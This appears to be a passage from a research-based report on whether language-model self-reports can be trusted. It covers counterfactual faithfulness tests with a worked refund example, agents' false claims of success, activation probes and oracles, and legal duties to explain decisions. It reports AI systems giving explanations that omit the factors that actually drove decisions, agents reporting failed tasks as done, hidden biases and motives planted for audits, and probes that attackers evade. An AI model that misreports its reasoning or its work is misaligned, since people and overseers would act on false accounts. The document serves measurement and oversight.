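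The 95.5% detection rate has a similar limit. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested a trained Gemma model on vectors computed in other ways and scaled to the same size. It detected at least 64% of those pointing in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but at most 9% of the others. They conclude that the model had learned to recognise a family of directions, not to notice interference in general. They also trained and tested the models only on artificial injections, so the result does not show that the models can report states arising in ordinary use.

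Other results suggest that training can help a model report information it already has. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that the untrained Gemma model already transformed injected vectors in much the same way as the trained one, and that training redirected this computation towards a report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues weakened the refusal behaviour that a model had learned in earlier training. The model then successfully reported injected concepts 24.1% of the time, up from 4.6%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This change involved no examples of introspection, so the model must already have had some of the necessary information.

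*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports something similar for preferences. It repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3 models, training them only to make the choices, not to report on them. A 32-billion-parameter model eventually reached a faithfulness score of 0.83 when asked about its preferences. Disabling parts of the model affected these accurate reports five or six layers earlier than it affected a less trained version's unfaithful reports. This suggests that the information about preferences had moved to where the model could use it in a report.

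There is also some evidence of wider transfer. Plunkett and colleagues found that training models to report the artificial preferences also improved their reports about preferences they already had. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to describe behaviours they had picked up in fine-tuning. It used a much more varied set of behaviours than earlier work and found that the skill carried over much more broadly. The paper leaves open whether this skill is strictly introspection. Varied training seems to help, but none of these studies shows that training one kind of self-report makes a model's other self-reports reliable.

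Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting what was in the records, but their behaviour changed during training, so the predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. Cheah and colleagues' method has the same weakness. Before training, they worked out which factors changed a model's answers, and they used these results as training labels without updating them as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of their gains may have come from the models' decisions drifting towards these labels.

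Repeating the measurements after each round of training would help with this, but Blandfort and Pawar suspect that some self-reports will remain out of reach. A model's response to one prompt depends on activations that exist while it processes that prompt, so training can in principle teach it to base a report on them. But no single run represents how often the model gives in to pushback across fifty subjects. Training can teach the model that rate as it would any other fact, and the next update can make it out of date.

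## How can a team measure self-reports in its own product?

A team can run a counterfactual test on its own product without access to the model's activations. This test suits products that make decisions and give reasons for them. To check other self-reports, the team needs to compare claims about actions with the logs and confidence scores with graded answers.

This section uses an invented example throughout. An online shop has a language model approve or refuse refund requests and write a short explanation of each decision for staff. The team suspects that the model is more likely to approve requests from customers who threaten a bad review, although the shop's policy says such threats should make no difference.

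### The procedure

1. List the factors that should affect the decision (days since delivery, proof of damage) and those that should not (a threat to post a review, spelling mistakes, the customer's name).
2. Take real requests and make two versions of each that differ in only one factor.
3. Make a control version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "I placed this order on my phone."
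4. Run every version several times, with the product's own system prompt, tools and settings.
5. For each pair, record whether the decision changed and whether the explanation named the factor.
6. Have people label a sample of the explanations without seeing the labels from the judge, the language model that does the rest.
7. Plant a known bias in a copy of the product and check that the test finds it.

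The list needs factors that should affect the decision as well as forbidden ones, because an assistant can ignore something it should consider. For example, it might cite proof of damage in every approval but make the same decisions when the proof is missing. A team that tested only forbidden factors would miss this.

Repeated runs separate the factor's influence from randomness. Suppose the assistant approves a borderline request half the time. If the team runs each version once, the two decisions will differ half the time even if the threat has no effect. With five runs per version, the team can count a decision as changed only if at least four runs approve one version and at least four refuse the other. If the threat has no effect, this request would meet that rule by chance about 7% of the time, and a request the assistant approves 80% of the time would meet it about 1% of the time. The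 team counts a decision as unchanged if at least four runs of each version agree on the same outcome, and it separately reports the number of pairs that fit neither rule.

A product that always picks the most probable token may need fewer runs. Rastogi ran his models this way, and none of the 1,264 choices changed when he repeated the question unedited.

Random changes would also make the disclosure rate look too low, as they do in the hint test.

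For each pair, the team should score only one explanation, chosen at random from the runs that included the threat and gave the more common decision. Five explanations of the same request will resemble one another, so counting them as five cases would make the result look more certain than it is.

### The refund assistant's results

Suppose the team ends up with 400 usable pairs:

| | Explanation named the threat | Explanation did not name it | Total |
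|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Decision did not change | 14 | 266 | 280 |
| Total | 62 | 338 | 400 |

The disclosure rate is 48 / 120 = 40%. With only 120 changed decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 49% (a 95% interval, by Wilson's method). The false mention rate is 14 / 280 = 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%. The correlation between influence and mention, which Siegel and colleagues call Phi-CCT, is

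(48 × 266 − 72 × 14) / √(120 × 280 × 62 × 338) = 11,760 / 26,535 ≈ 0.44

The team's most urgent finding is that a threat, which should make no difference, changed 30% of the decisions. The team should fix this however good the explanations are.

The team can also conclude that staff shouldn't rely on the explanations to catch this problem. The threat changed the decision in 48 of the 62 cases (77%) where the explanation mentioned it, so a mention is a good reason to review the request. But the threat also changed the decision in 72 of the 338 cases (21%) where the explanation didn't mention it, which is not much lower than the 30% staff would expect without reading any explanation.

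These figures apply only to requests that contain a threat, so they don't show how many of the shop's refunds are affected. They also don't show that the assistant is hiding anything, or how well its explanations cover other factors.

The team should report both rates as well as the correlation, because the correlation also depends on how often the factor matters. A score calculated over all pairs can be even more misleading. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes one that counts a pair as a failure only if the answer changed and the explanation omitted the reason. The refund assistant would score 82% on this measure. If the threat changed only 8 of the 400 decisions, the assistant would score 98% even if it never disclosed the threat. The paper therefore also reports the share of changed answers whose explanations mention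 the change.

### How many pairs does a team need?

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired decisions, compares the number of changes in each direction. If a factor has no effect, each change is equally likely to go from refusal to approval or the other way. If six decisions change, all six would then go in the same direction about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). Six is the smallest number of changes that can get below the usual 5% limit.

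Suppose a factor changes only 2% of the assistant's decisions, always towards approval, and its decisions never otherwise vary. The team then needs about 400 pairs for an 80% chance of seeing at least six changes.

Most assistants do vary, and their random changes make a small effect harder to see. The number of pairs needed is then roughly

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of pairs whose two decisions differ for any reason, and δ is the factor's net effect on the approval rate. The 7.85 comes from the 5% limit and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a team tests 100 factors that have no effect, about five will pass the 5% limit by luck, so it should divide the limit by the number of factors. This raises 7.85 to about 18.7. For a net effect of 2 percentage points, the formula gives:

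| Pairs whose decisions differ for any reason | Pairs needed for one factor | Pairs needed for each of 100 factors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 4,700 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 9,300 |

Repeating each run reduces the random changes, but it doesn't necessarily save money. Running each version of 1,000 pairs five times costs more than running each version of 3,900 pairs once. A team that only wants to know whether a factor matters may do better with more pairs and single runs. But measuring disclosure requires repeats, because the team has to identify *which* decisions the factor changed.

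Measuring disclosure takes far more data when an influence rarely changes decisions. At a rate of 2%, the team would need about 6,000 pairs to collect 120 changed decisions. With 400 pairs, it would have about eight, too few for a useful estimate. The team can find more changes by choosing borderline requests, as long as it doesn't report the resulting rate as typical of its traffic.

### Finding factors that nobody suspected

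The refund team tested the threat because it already suspected a problem. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors that nobody has thought of, and applied it to seven models that screened job applicants, approved loans or admitted students.

For each task, the researchers showed a language model 30 inputs without the decisions and asked what might influence the decision. Another model then wrote pairs of inputs for each suggested factor, and the researchers ran McNemar's test on up to 2,500 pairs. To focus on influences that the models mostly left out, they dropped any factor that the models cited in their reasoning for more than 30% of the changed decisions.

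They found 52 such influences, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Many involved gender or race, which earlier researchers had identified by hand. Others were new, such as Spanish fluency in hiring and writing style in loans. When an applicant asked for a $73,937 holiday loan in casual language, Gemma 3 27B refused and called the holiday a "significant red flag". It approved the same application when the language was formal. Overall, formal language raised the model's approval rate by 4.4 percentage points, but its reasoning cited the tone in only 2.4% of the decisions that changed.

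The models cited most of the factors that influenced them. On the loan task, 99 factors had a significant effect on the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and the model cited 96 of them often enough that the researchers dropped those 96. A team that tests only obvious factors such as income will therefore probably get a reassuring result.

Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that, at January 2026 prices, preparation costs $80 to $200 and the runs cost $10 to $350 for 1,000 inputs, 100 factors and one model. The search can find only the factors the language model suggests, so a team should add ideas from the staff who handle complaints.

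Arcuschin and colleagues also checked whether their method could detect biases they had planted. In the system prompt, they told Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise a factor, and either to keep this out of its reasoning or to state it openly. The method correctly dropped all 40 open biases and found 34 of the 40 secret ones. It missed the other six because the judge wrongly classified the reasoning as citing them. The refund team could check its own test in the same way, by telling a copy of its assistant to favour customers who mention a pet and never to say so. If the copy obeys and the test doesn't detect the bias, the team would need to fix the test.

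### How the test can give a wrong answer

#### Edits that change too much

A language model asked to edit one factor often changes others too. Arcuschin and colleagues had a second model check the pairs and dropped 235 of 556 factors (42%) as a result. For example, they tried to test school prestige in hiring by swapping an Ivy League university for a community college, but the edit often also changed a bachelor's degree to an associate degree. Edits meant to shorten a CV also removed achievements. Some pairs that passed the check still had odd combinations, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia.

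Changing one feature at a time also misses factors that matter only in combination, as Mayne and colleagues point out. For example, a threat to leave a bad review might matter only on expensive orders. The refund team can check for this by comparing its results for cheap and expensive orders.

The control version shows whether any added sentence has a similar effect, since Rastogi found that irrelevant sentences can. If the sentence about the phone changes almost as many decisions as the threat does, the team has learned that the assistant is unstable, but has learned little about how it responds to threats.

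#### A judge that is too lenient or too strict

A lenient judge might count "we value your feedback" as naming the threat, while a strict one might miss "given the customer's plan to go public". Keyword searches have similar problems. Cheah and colleagues searched for different forms of the inserted word and acknowledge that this misses synonyms and paraphrases. Young found that the choice of method can change the measured rate considerably.

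*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that an imperfect judge generally gives a biased rate, and estimates its errors from a sample that people have also labelled. Sensitivity is the share of real mentions that the judge recognises. Specificity is the share of explanations without a mention that it correctly marks as such. A team can then correct the judge's figure:

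true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the refund team's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, correcting for its errors raises the disclosure rate only from 40% to 41% but lowers the false mention rate from 5% to zero. The judge's errors could account for all 14 false mentions.

The correction is only as accurate as the human labels. If the judge recognises 45 of 50 real mentions, its true sensitivity could be between 79% and 96%. A random sample of 100 refund explanations would contain only about 16 that the judge marked as naming the threat, so the team may want to add more of those. It would then need to weight them to match their real share before calculating the two rates.

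People also disagree about what counts as a mention. When two members of Arcuschin's team labelled 100 responses, their agreement was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight language models matched the human consensus in 84% to 90% of cases. GPT-4.1 mini did better than the larger GPT-5.2 Pro, so a more expensive model isn't necessarily a better judge.

The team should instruct the judge to count denials separately. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as cited even if the reasoning dismissed it as irrelevant, which made sense for their purpose because a reader would at least see the factor. But if the refund assistant writes "the threat of a review played no part in this decision" when the threat did change the decision, staff are worse off than if the assistant had not mentioned the threat.

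#### A program that misreads the decision

A program that extracts decisions from text can fail without anyone noticing. Rastogi's early program mistook rejected options for choices, and it recognised only the letters A to D, although some questions had six options. Fixing the letter range let it read 134 of the 155 answers it had been unable to read. Another rule searched for "son" to find statements about parents, but it also matched "person" and "Johnson".

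The refund team can avoid most of this by checking whether the software issued or refused the refund. If it has to use the text instead, it should compare the program's output with a few hundred responses that people have read, including examples of every kind the program couldn't read.

#### A summary tested as if it were the original

If staff see only a summary of the model's reasoning, the team should test that summary. The score then depends on both the model and the summariser, so the team should record which text it tested and never compare a score for summaries with one for full reasoning.

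### When to repeat the test

The results apply to one configuration of the product. A team should repeat the test when it changes any of the following:

- **The model**, including its version or reasoning setting. If the provider can update a model without changing its name, the team should also test on a schedule.
- **The system prompt.** A new line about protecting the shop's reputation could make review threats matter more.
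- **The tools.** Access to a customer's order history gives the assistant new factors to use and to leave out.
- **The explanation format.** A one-sentence limit leaves less room to name a factor, and even a small change in how the product asks for reasons can change what the model discloses.

The team also needs to test again after a fix. If it adds "ignore threats of bad reviews" to the system prompt, the assistant may start writing that it ignored the threat while still giving in to it, so only the paired decisions will show whether the fix worked. The team can reuse the old pairs to compare versions, but it should add new ones if it used the old ones to adjust the prompt.

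A small difference between versions may not reflect a real change. Suppose the original assistant names the threat in 48 of 120 changed decisions (40%) and the updated one does so in 60 of 120 (50%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 points worse to 22.5 points better. The judge may also make different errors on the new model's writing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a correction worked out for one model suits another, and notes that even a modest remaining bias can reverse the result of a close comparison. The team should therefore have people label a new sample after each change of model.

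### Why a published score does not transfer

A published faithfulness score depends on the task, the factors, the prompt and the judge, and a product usually differs in all four. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models' reasoning can cite a factor often in one task but rarely in another. English proficiency influenced three models' loan decisions, but their reasoning rarely cited it. In a hiring test, it changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, and the reasoning cited it 79% of the time.

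Scores from artificial hints may be a particularly poor guide. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged such hints 59% of the time and other models only 7%. A team can't assume from this result that switching to a reasoning model would make its explanations more faithful, because Arcuschin and colleagues found no such advantage on loans when they compared QwQ-32B with a standard model built on the same base. The two models cited almost the same share of influential factors often enough for those factors to be dropped (97.0% and 97.2%), and each mostly left out three influences. The hints were explicit statements in the prompt, which a model can easily repeat, whereas a loan application doesn't state the model's preference for formal writing.

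## Which product features may depend on a self-report, and what can replace it?

A team that has measured roughly how often its product's self-reports are wrong still has to decide what the product may do with them. It can settle most cases by asking whether someone can check a report before a person or program acts on it, and how much harm a false report would do if nobody noticed. A program that pays a claim because the model wrote "95% sure", for example, has acted on a self-report.

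The answers lead to one of three policies:

- The report may stand alone if a false one costs less than checking would.
- The report may only prompt a check if a false one is costly and there is time to check. The result of the check then decides what happens.
- The product must not use the report if a false one is costly and nobody can check it in time. The team has to get the information elsewhere.

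A team can use a self-report without checking it when a check would cost more than the expected loss from relying on the report. That is the case when p × L < c, where p is the share of reports that are false, L is the average loss from a false one and c is the cost of a check. Suppose a film app's explanations are wrong 10% of the time and each wrong one costs the company a cent in goodwill. A check is then worth making only if it costs less than a tenth of a cent. The average loss is a bad guide when one false report could do irreversible damage, such as the loss of a database, so the team should then plan for the worst plausible loss.

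A check also needs evidence from outside the model. When the New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real, its answer was just another self-report.

This rule is an inference from the evidence in earlier sections, not a published standard. Developers' guidance directly supports it for an agent's claim to have finished its work, but the restrictions on the other features in the table are inferences.

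| Feature | What the self-report may do | Substitute or check | Ready for products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why this answer?" button | Stand alone if little depends on it, otherwise prompt a check | Checked citations, source passages, reruns without a factor | Yes, though reruns are slow and costly in live use |
| Agent's "done" status | Prompt a check | The state of the system, test results, action logs | Yes |
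| Automatic approval above a stated confidence | Nothing by itself | A cut-off measured on graded answers | Yes, with enough graded answers |
| Audit trail made of explanations | Nothing | Saved inputs, settings, tool calls and outcomes | Yes |
| Incident analysis by asking the model | Prompt a check | Logs, reruns with one part removed | Yes |
| "I ignored the applicant's sex" | Nothing | Paired tests | Yes, for overall rates |
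| Answers about privacy or data use | Nothing | The current policy and the user's settings | Yes |

Tools that read activations could in principle help with several of these features, but most of them are still research.

### What a false "done" costs

Suppose a travel company's agents try to change 1,000 bookings a day. They fail on 3% of them and report 40% of those failures as successes, so customers get 12 false "done" messages a day. If the agents also report every real success, they send 982 "done" messages in total, and 98.8% of these are true. A manager who spot-checks 20 of these messages a day will therefore find nothing wrong on nearly four days out of five.

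The 40% figure is realistic. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in simulated customer service. On airline and retail tasks, the agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. Across all tasks, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

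The company can look for the false messages in several ways. Assume a person takes five minutes to review a task, at a cost of $3. A script that looks up the booking costs two cents per task and raises a false alarm on 1% of the successful ones. The company could also use a classifier like the one Advani trained, which flags suspicious conversations by their words and word pairs. The table applies the error rates Advani measured at three settings to the company's 982 messages.

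| Method | Tasks a person reviews | False messages found, of 12 | Cost per day | Cost per false message found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, strict setting | 21 | 6.1 | $63 | $10 |
| Classifier, medium setting | 61 | 8.6 | $183 | $21 |
| Classifier, loose setting | 155 | 10.7 | $465 | $43 |
| A person reviews every "done" | 982 | 12 | $2,946 | $246 |
| A script looks up every booking and a person reviews its alarms | 22 | 12 | $86 | $7 |

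The script is the best choice even if it costs some money to write and maintain. It is possible because a changed booking leaves a record that software can look up. An agent that drafts a complaint letter leaves no such record, so the company would have to choose among the other rows.

The average costs in the last column can mislead that choice, because each extra false message costs more to find with each step down the table. Moving from the strict to the medium setting finds extra messages at about $48 each, which is just worthwhile if an unnoticed one costs the company $50. The loose setting finds more at about $134 each. Reviewing everything by hand finds the last one or two at about $1,900 each, which makes sense only if a missed error is very expensive.

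The classifier rows also overstate how well a classifier would work on a new product. When Advani trained a classifier on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, its AUROC recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. The travel company would have to review every task for about four days to collect 50 false messages.

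Second language models that read the conversation were poor at detecting false successes in Advani's tests. When each method could flag 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best of these judges found 13%, little more than the 10% that random selection would find on average. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the agent had succeeded, and giving them the exact task requirements didn't help. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker that Yang and colleagues built with the newer GPT-6 Astra caught most unfaithful claims, but only because it compared each claim with the records.

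False reports may also become rarer when someone else can see the result. In Advani's telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, and only 3% of failures ended in a false claim of success. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain, which also differs from the others in other ways.

### Tests, logs and second opinions

Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, advises developers to have Claude "show evidence rather than asserting success", for example with test output. It also describes a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish and blocks it from stopping until a check passes. But after eight blocks in a row, the software lets the agent stop. A product that assumes the check has passed because the agent has stopped will therefore show some false "done" messages, so it should read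 the result of the check itself.

Anthropic also recommends review by a second agent. *Give Claude a feedback loop* suggests a final check by an agent with a fresh context, so that the assumptions behind the code don't influence its judgment. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes a service in which a separate agent grades the outcome against a rubric and sends failures back. Advani's results suggest that such a reviewer is much more useful if it runs the program or queries the database than if it reads the first agent's account.

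Test results are also limited, because a test covers only the conditions it exercises. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a function would filter out sessions already in the main list before showing its results. The agent had written the filter and the recorded tests passed, but the code did not handle the condition the agent said it would. Of the 339 claims that agents withdrew, 71 were of this kind.

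Action logs show what an agent did but not how well it did it. In 17.8% of the reviews that Smyth and colleagues counted as covering every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Logs that record which lines reached the agent's context are a good guide to what it could have found. Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when all the relevant lines had reached their context and 1.8% when they had not. A team can use these logs to reject an incomplete review, but a log showing that the agent read everything does not show that it understood what it read.

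A check should also cover how the agent got its result. *MCAIR* (2026) tries to detect false completion reports from a model's internal representations. It counts a report as unfaithful if the agent quietly used a substitute source or guessed a default answer. The travel company's script checks whether the booking changed, so it would miss an agent that could not open the customer's request and guessed the new date.

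### Citations and reruns in place of stated reasons

The easiest way to improve a "why this answer?" button is to show sources. If an assistant answers staff questions from a company handbook, a program can confirm that the passage it quotes appears in the handbook. A person can then judge whether the passage supports the answer, or a second model can, with some risk of error. Checking that sources exist would have caught the lawyers' invented cases, if the program had searched a real legal database.

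A checked citation shows that a passage supports the answer, but not that the model used the passage. The model may have answered from its training data and then found a passage that agreed. To test this, the product can remove the passage and run the question again. If the new answer no longer includes the 25 days of staff leave, the passage mattered. If it still does, the team can't conclude much, because another page may give the same figure. Removing both pages would settle that, but the number of combinations of pages to test grows quickly, so such reruns are practical only for important answers.

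Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that checking an explanation by editing the input is unreliable for language models. The same input can produce different answers, and removing a comma can change the result. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed, or refuse to answer when the cut text reads oddly. Repeated runs and a control edit deal with much of the first two problems. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged prediction can itself be a finding, because an explanation that credits words whose removal changes nothing probably did not give the real basis of the answer. Unnatural text is harder to deal with, and the best remedy is to replace a detail with a realistic alternative instead of deleting it.

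Changing a detail is also the right way to test a model's claim that it ignored a protected attribute, such as an applicant's sex. Nobody can verify this claim by reading one decision, and a false claim can mean unlawful discrimination. Paired applications that differ only in sex show how often that attribute changes the outcome. They can't show for certain whether it affected a particular applicant, though rerunning that application several times can provide evidence. Deleting the "sex" field doesn't solve the problem, because a first name or membership of a women's football club can also reveal the applicant's sex.

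Such a statement may well be true. Mayne and colleagues found little sign of hidden social bias in most of their datasets, but Arcuschin and colleagues did find some in their screening tests, and a reader can't tell which situation applies. Developers can't vouch for the explanations either. In the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated test of how faithful the model's reasoning was. Whether a generated reason could satisfy a legal duty to explain a decision is a separate question.

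### A measured cut-off for automatic approval

A product that approves a request whenever the model states at least 95% confidence leaves no time to check the answer, and the support assistant from the earlier example was right in only 80% of such cases. Measured confidence can replace the self-report. The team chooses a score, grades a sample of answers, and sets the cut-off where the error rate is acceptable.

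*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites two reports that a model's activations may contain a signal of uncertainty that does not show up in its stated confidence. A product team with access only to the model's text can't use that signal.

Automatic approval also makes grading harder. If staff review only the requests below the cut-off, the team gets no new grades for those above it and won't notice if the error rate among those requests rises. The team should also send staff a random sample of approved requests. If the cut-off is meant to keep errors under 1%, the sample needs at least about 300 requests, even if none has an error, because at a true error rate of 1%, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

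### Records for audits and incidents

An audit trail should let someone find out later what happened and why. A file of the model's explanations contains only what the model wrote about its decisions, and if an explanation omits a cause, an auditor can't tell from the file. The product should save the full input (including the system prompt and any retrieved documents), the model's version and settings, each tool call with its result, the output, and the name of anyone who approved it. It can also save the explanation as one more output.

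With that record, an investigator can rerun the decision and change one thing at a time. This is no longer possible if the provider withdraws the model, and a rerun may not reproduce the original answer because of randomness. The records will often contain personal data, so the company also has to decide how long to keep them and who may read them.

After an incident, investigators can reasonably start by asking the model what went wrong, as long as they then test what it says. For example, they could test the Replit agent's claim that a rollback would not work. If the logs do not record the step in question and nobody can reproduce the failure, the incident report should list the cause as unknown rather than give the model's account as the cause.

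Software can answer questions about privacy without the model. When a user asks whether the company trains on their conversations, it can look up the account's setting and show it with the relevant sentence of the current policy. A model that composes its own answer might describe an old policy or another company's. But the setting and policy are reliable only if they are kept consistent with what the company's systems do. For example, the company might promise to delete data after 30 days while a forgotten backup keeps it for a year, and only an inspection of the systems would reveal that.

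### Tools that read activations

A product can read a model's activations instead of relying on its words. Google trained probes (small classifiers of activations) to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work informed the probes now running in the public version of Gemini. A probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The best probes did about as well as a language model asked to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain 8% of requests to a language model seemed to reduce errors further, although the margins of error were wide.

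These probes test for one narrow property of the user's request and do not check whether an explanation is faithful. They are also fragile. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until Kramár and colleagues redesigned them, and attackers who adapt their prompts can still often get past them.

A probe can also stop working when the developer updates the model, because the activations change while the probe stays the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines this problem for twelve kinds of update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares ways to detect it. Running harmless prompts through the updated model and counting false alarms at the probe's existing cut-off detected most of the damaging updates. Checking whether the probe still ranked prompts correctly missed most of them. A general test for changed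 activations also detected most of them, but it flagged about half of the harmless updates as well.

Other tools turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that uses two additional copies of a model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

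Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports some success with this in safety audits. In one test, researchers gave a model a hidden motive, and an auditor had to discover it without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and under 3% without it. Anthropic also used the tool to find training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. But the tool's descriptions can be wrong, and some mention details that are not in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so running it over a long conversation takes too much computation.

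A tool can reconstruct a model's activations well even when its descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small Qwen model in which researchers began a tool's training with deliberately false descriptions. The tool reconstructed the activations almost as well as a normally trained one (68% of the variance compared with 70%), although 99.3% of its claims did not fit the text. Only 7.6% of the normally trained tool's claims did fit. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 does much better, but while 64% of its claims about the general theme fit the text, only 24% of its claims about specific details do.

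Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that they invent content, give vague answers and offer no way to verify that an answer is faithful. An oracle may also infer the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case it reveals nothing beyond what the text already shows. In an informal trial described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model wrote fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, and two of those were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions about its claims worked about as well.

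A company that runs its own model can use a probe to answer a narrow, well-tested question. Written descriptions of activations can give researchers leads, but a product should not show them to users as the reason for an answer, because they are one model's account of another and need checking as much as a self-report does.

### The case against a blanket ban

Despite these weaknesses, self-reports are useful in some products. They cost almost nothing to produce, and in Mayne and colleagues' tests, explanations helped predict every model's decisions. Misleading explanations were too common for a product to rely on self-reports in high-stakes decisions, but many uses don't involve such decisions.

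Debugging is the clearest example of a feature that may depend on self-reports, because a developer who tests a wrong hypothesis loses little more than time. Anthropic's engineering guidance recommends having agents write out their reasoning and feedback during evaluations, which helps developers investigate why agents do or don't call certain tools. Sanity's *How to get product feedback from agents* describes a tool that the content-management company gives agents for reporting problems. When a call fails in an unexpected way, the error message includes an invitation to file a report. Sanity leaves out the invitation for ordinary validation errors, which agents usually fix on the next attempt, because it would otherwise receive too many reports.

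Suppose the refund shop's agent explains that it did not use the tool for bank transfers because its description mentions only card payments. A developer can rewrite the description and run the same fifty requests again. If the agent now uses the tool, the problem is fixed, whether or not the explanation was faithful. To learn whether that wording was the cause, the developer would also have to try a rewrite that still mentions only card payments.

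Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations partly by whether they help people make good decisions, and that an explanation can do this even if it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. For instance, a medical model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor, who would examine the text as an argument.

They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to undercut this. The two positions are compatible if people check the facts in an explanation before acting on them. When the refund assistant writes "I refused because the receipt is missing", staff can look for the receipt and decide the request themselves. They can't confirm that the missing receipt caused the refusal, but they don't need to for this decision. They would need to know the cause to judge whether the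 assistant treats customers fairly, so the explanation doesn't help with that.

Even then, an explanation can do harm by directing attention to the facts it mentions. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that people find explanations persuasive when the model's answer is wrong. They propose comparing people's decisions with and without explanations but report no such experiment. The shop could run one by hiding the explanations from half its staff for a month, then comparing how many refunds each group got wrong and how long the decisions took.

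## Can a model's explanation meet a legal duty to give reasons?

A lender that refuses a loan often has a legal duty to tell the applicant why, while an online shop that refuses a refund can mostly decide how much to explain. A language model can write the lender's explanation in seconds, but several of the laws that impose this duty require an account of how the decision was actually made, and a model's explanation may not provide one.

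### Justification and actual cause

A justification is a reason that would support a decision, whether or not the decision was based on it. Low income can justify refusing a loan even if the lender never looked at the applicant's income.

Laws on automated decisions often require the actual cause because people act on the reasons they receive. A loan applicant told that her income was too low may send payslips to show that the lender got the figure wrong, or wait for a pay rise before she applies again. Both waste her time if something else led to the refusal. The actual cause also matters because a respectable justification can hide discrimination.

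The table shows five such duties as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | What it must contain | Does it mention language models? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller (the organisation that decides how to use the data) | On request, meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision | No | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system) | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Probably applies since August 2026, but disputable |
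| US Regulation B | The creditor | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | No | In force |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | The deployer | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role | Yes, in its exceptions | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | The business that uses the system | On request, how the system processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it | Defines systems by what they do | Apply from 1 January 2027 |

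### The GDPR and the ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the most important ruling on the duty to explain under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

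The Court decided she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not easily understand them. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company had to explain the real one. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

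The Court also said that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out with a counterfactual test, without asking a model for its reasons.

The ruling concerns a credit score and does not mention language models. Still, it is a fairly safe inference that a reason written by a model does not meet the legal duty if it does not match how the system reached its decision.

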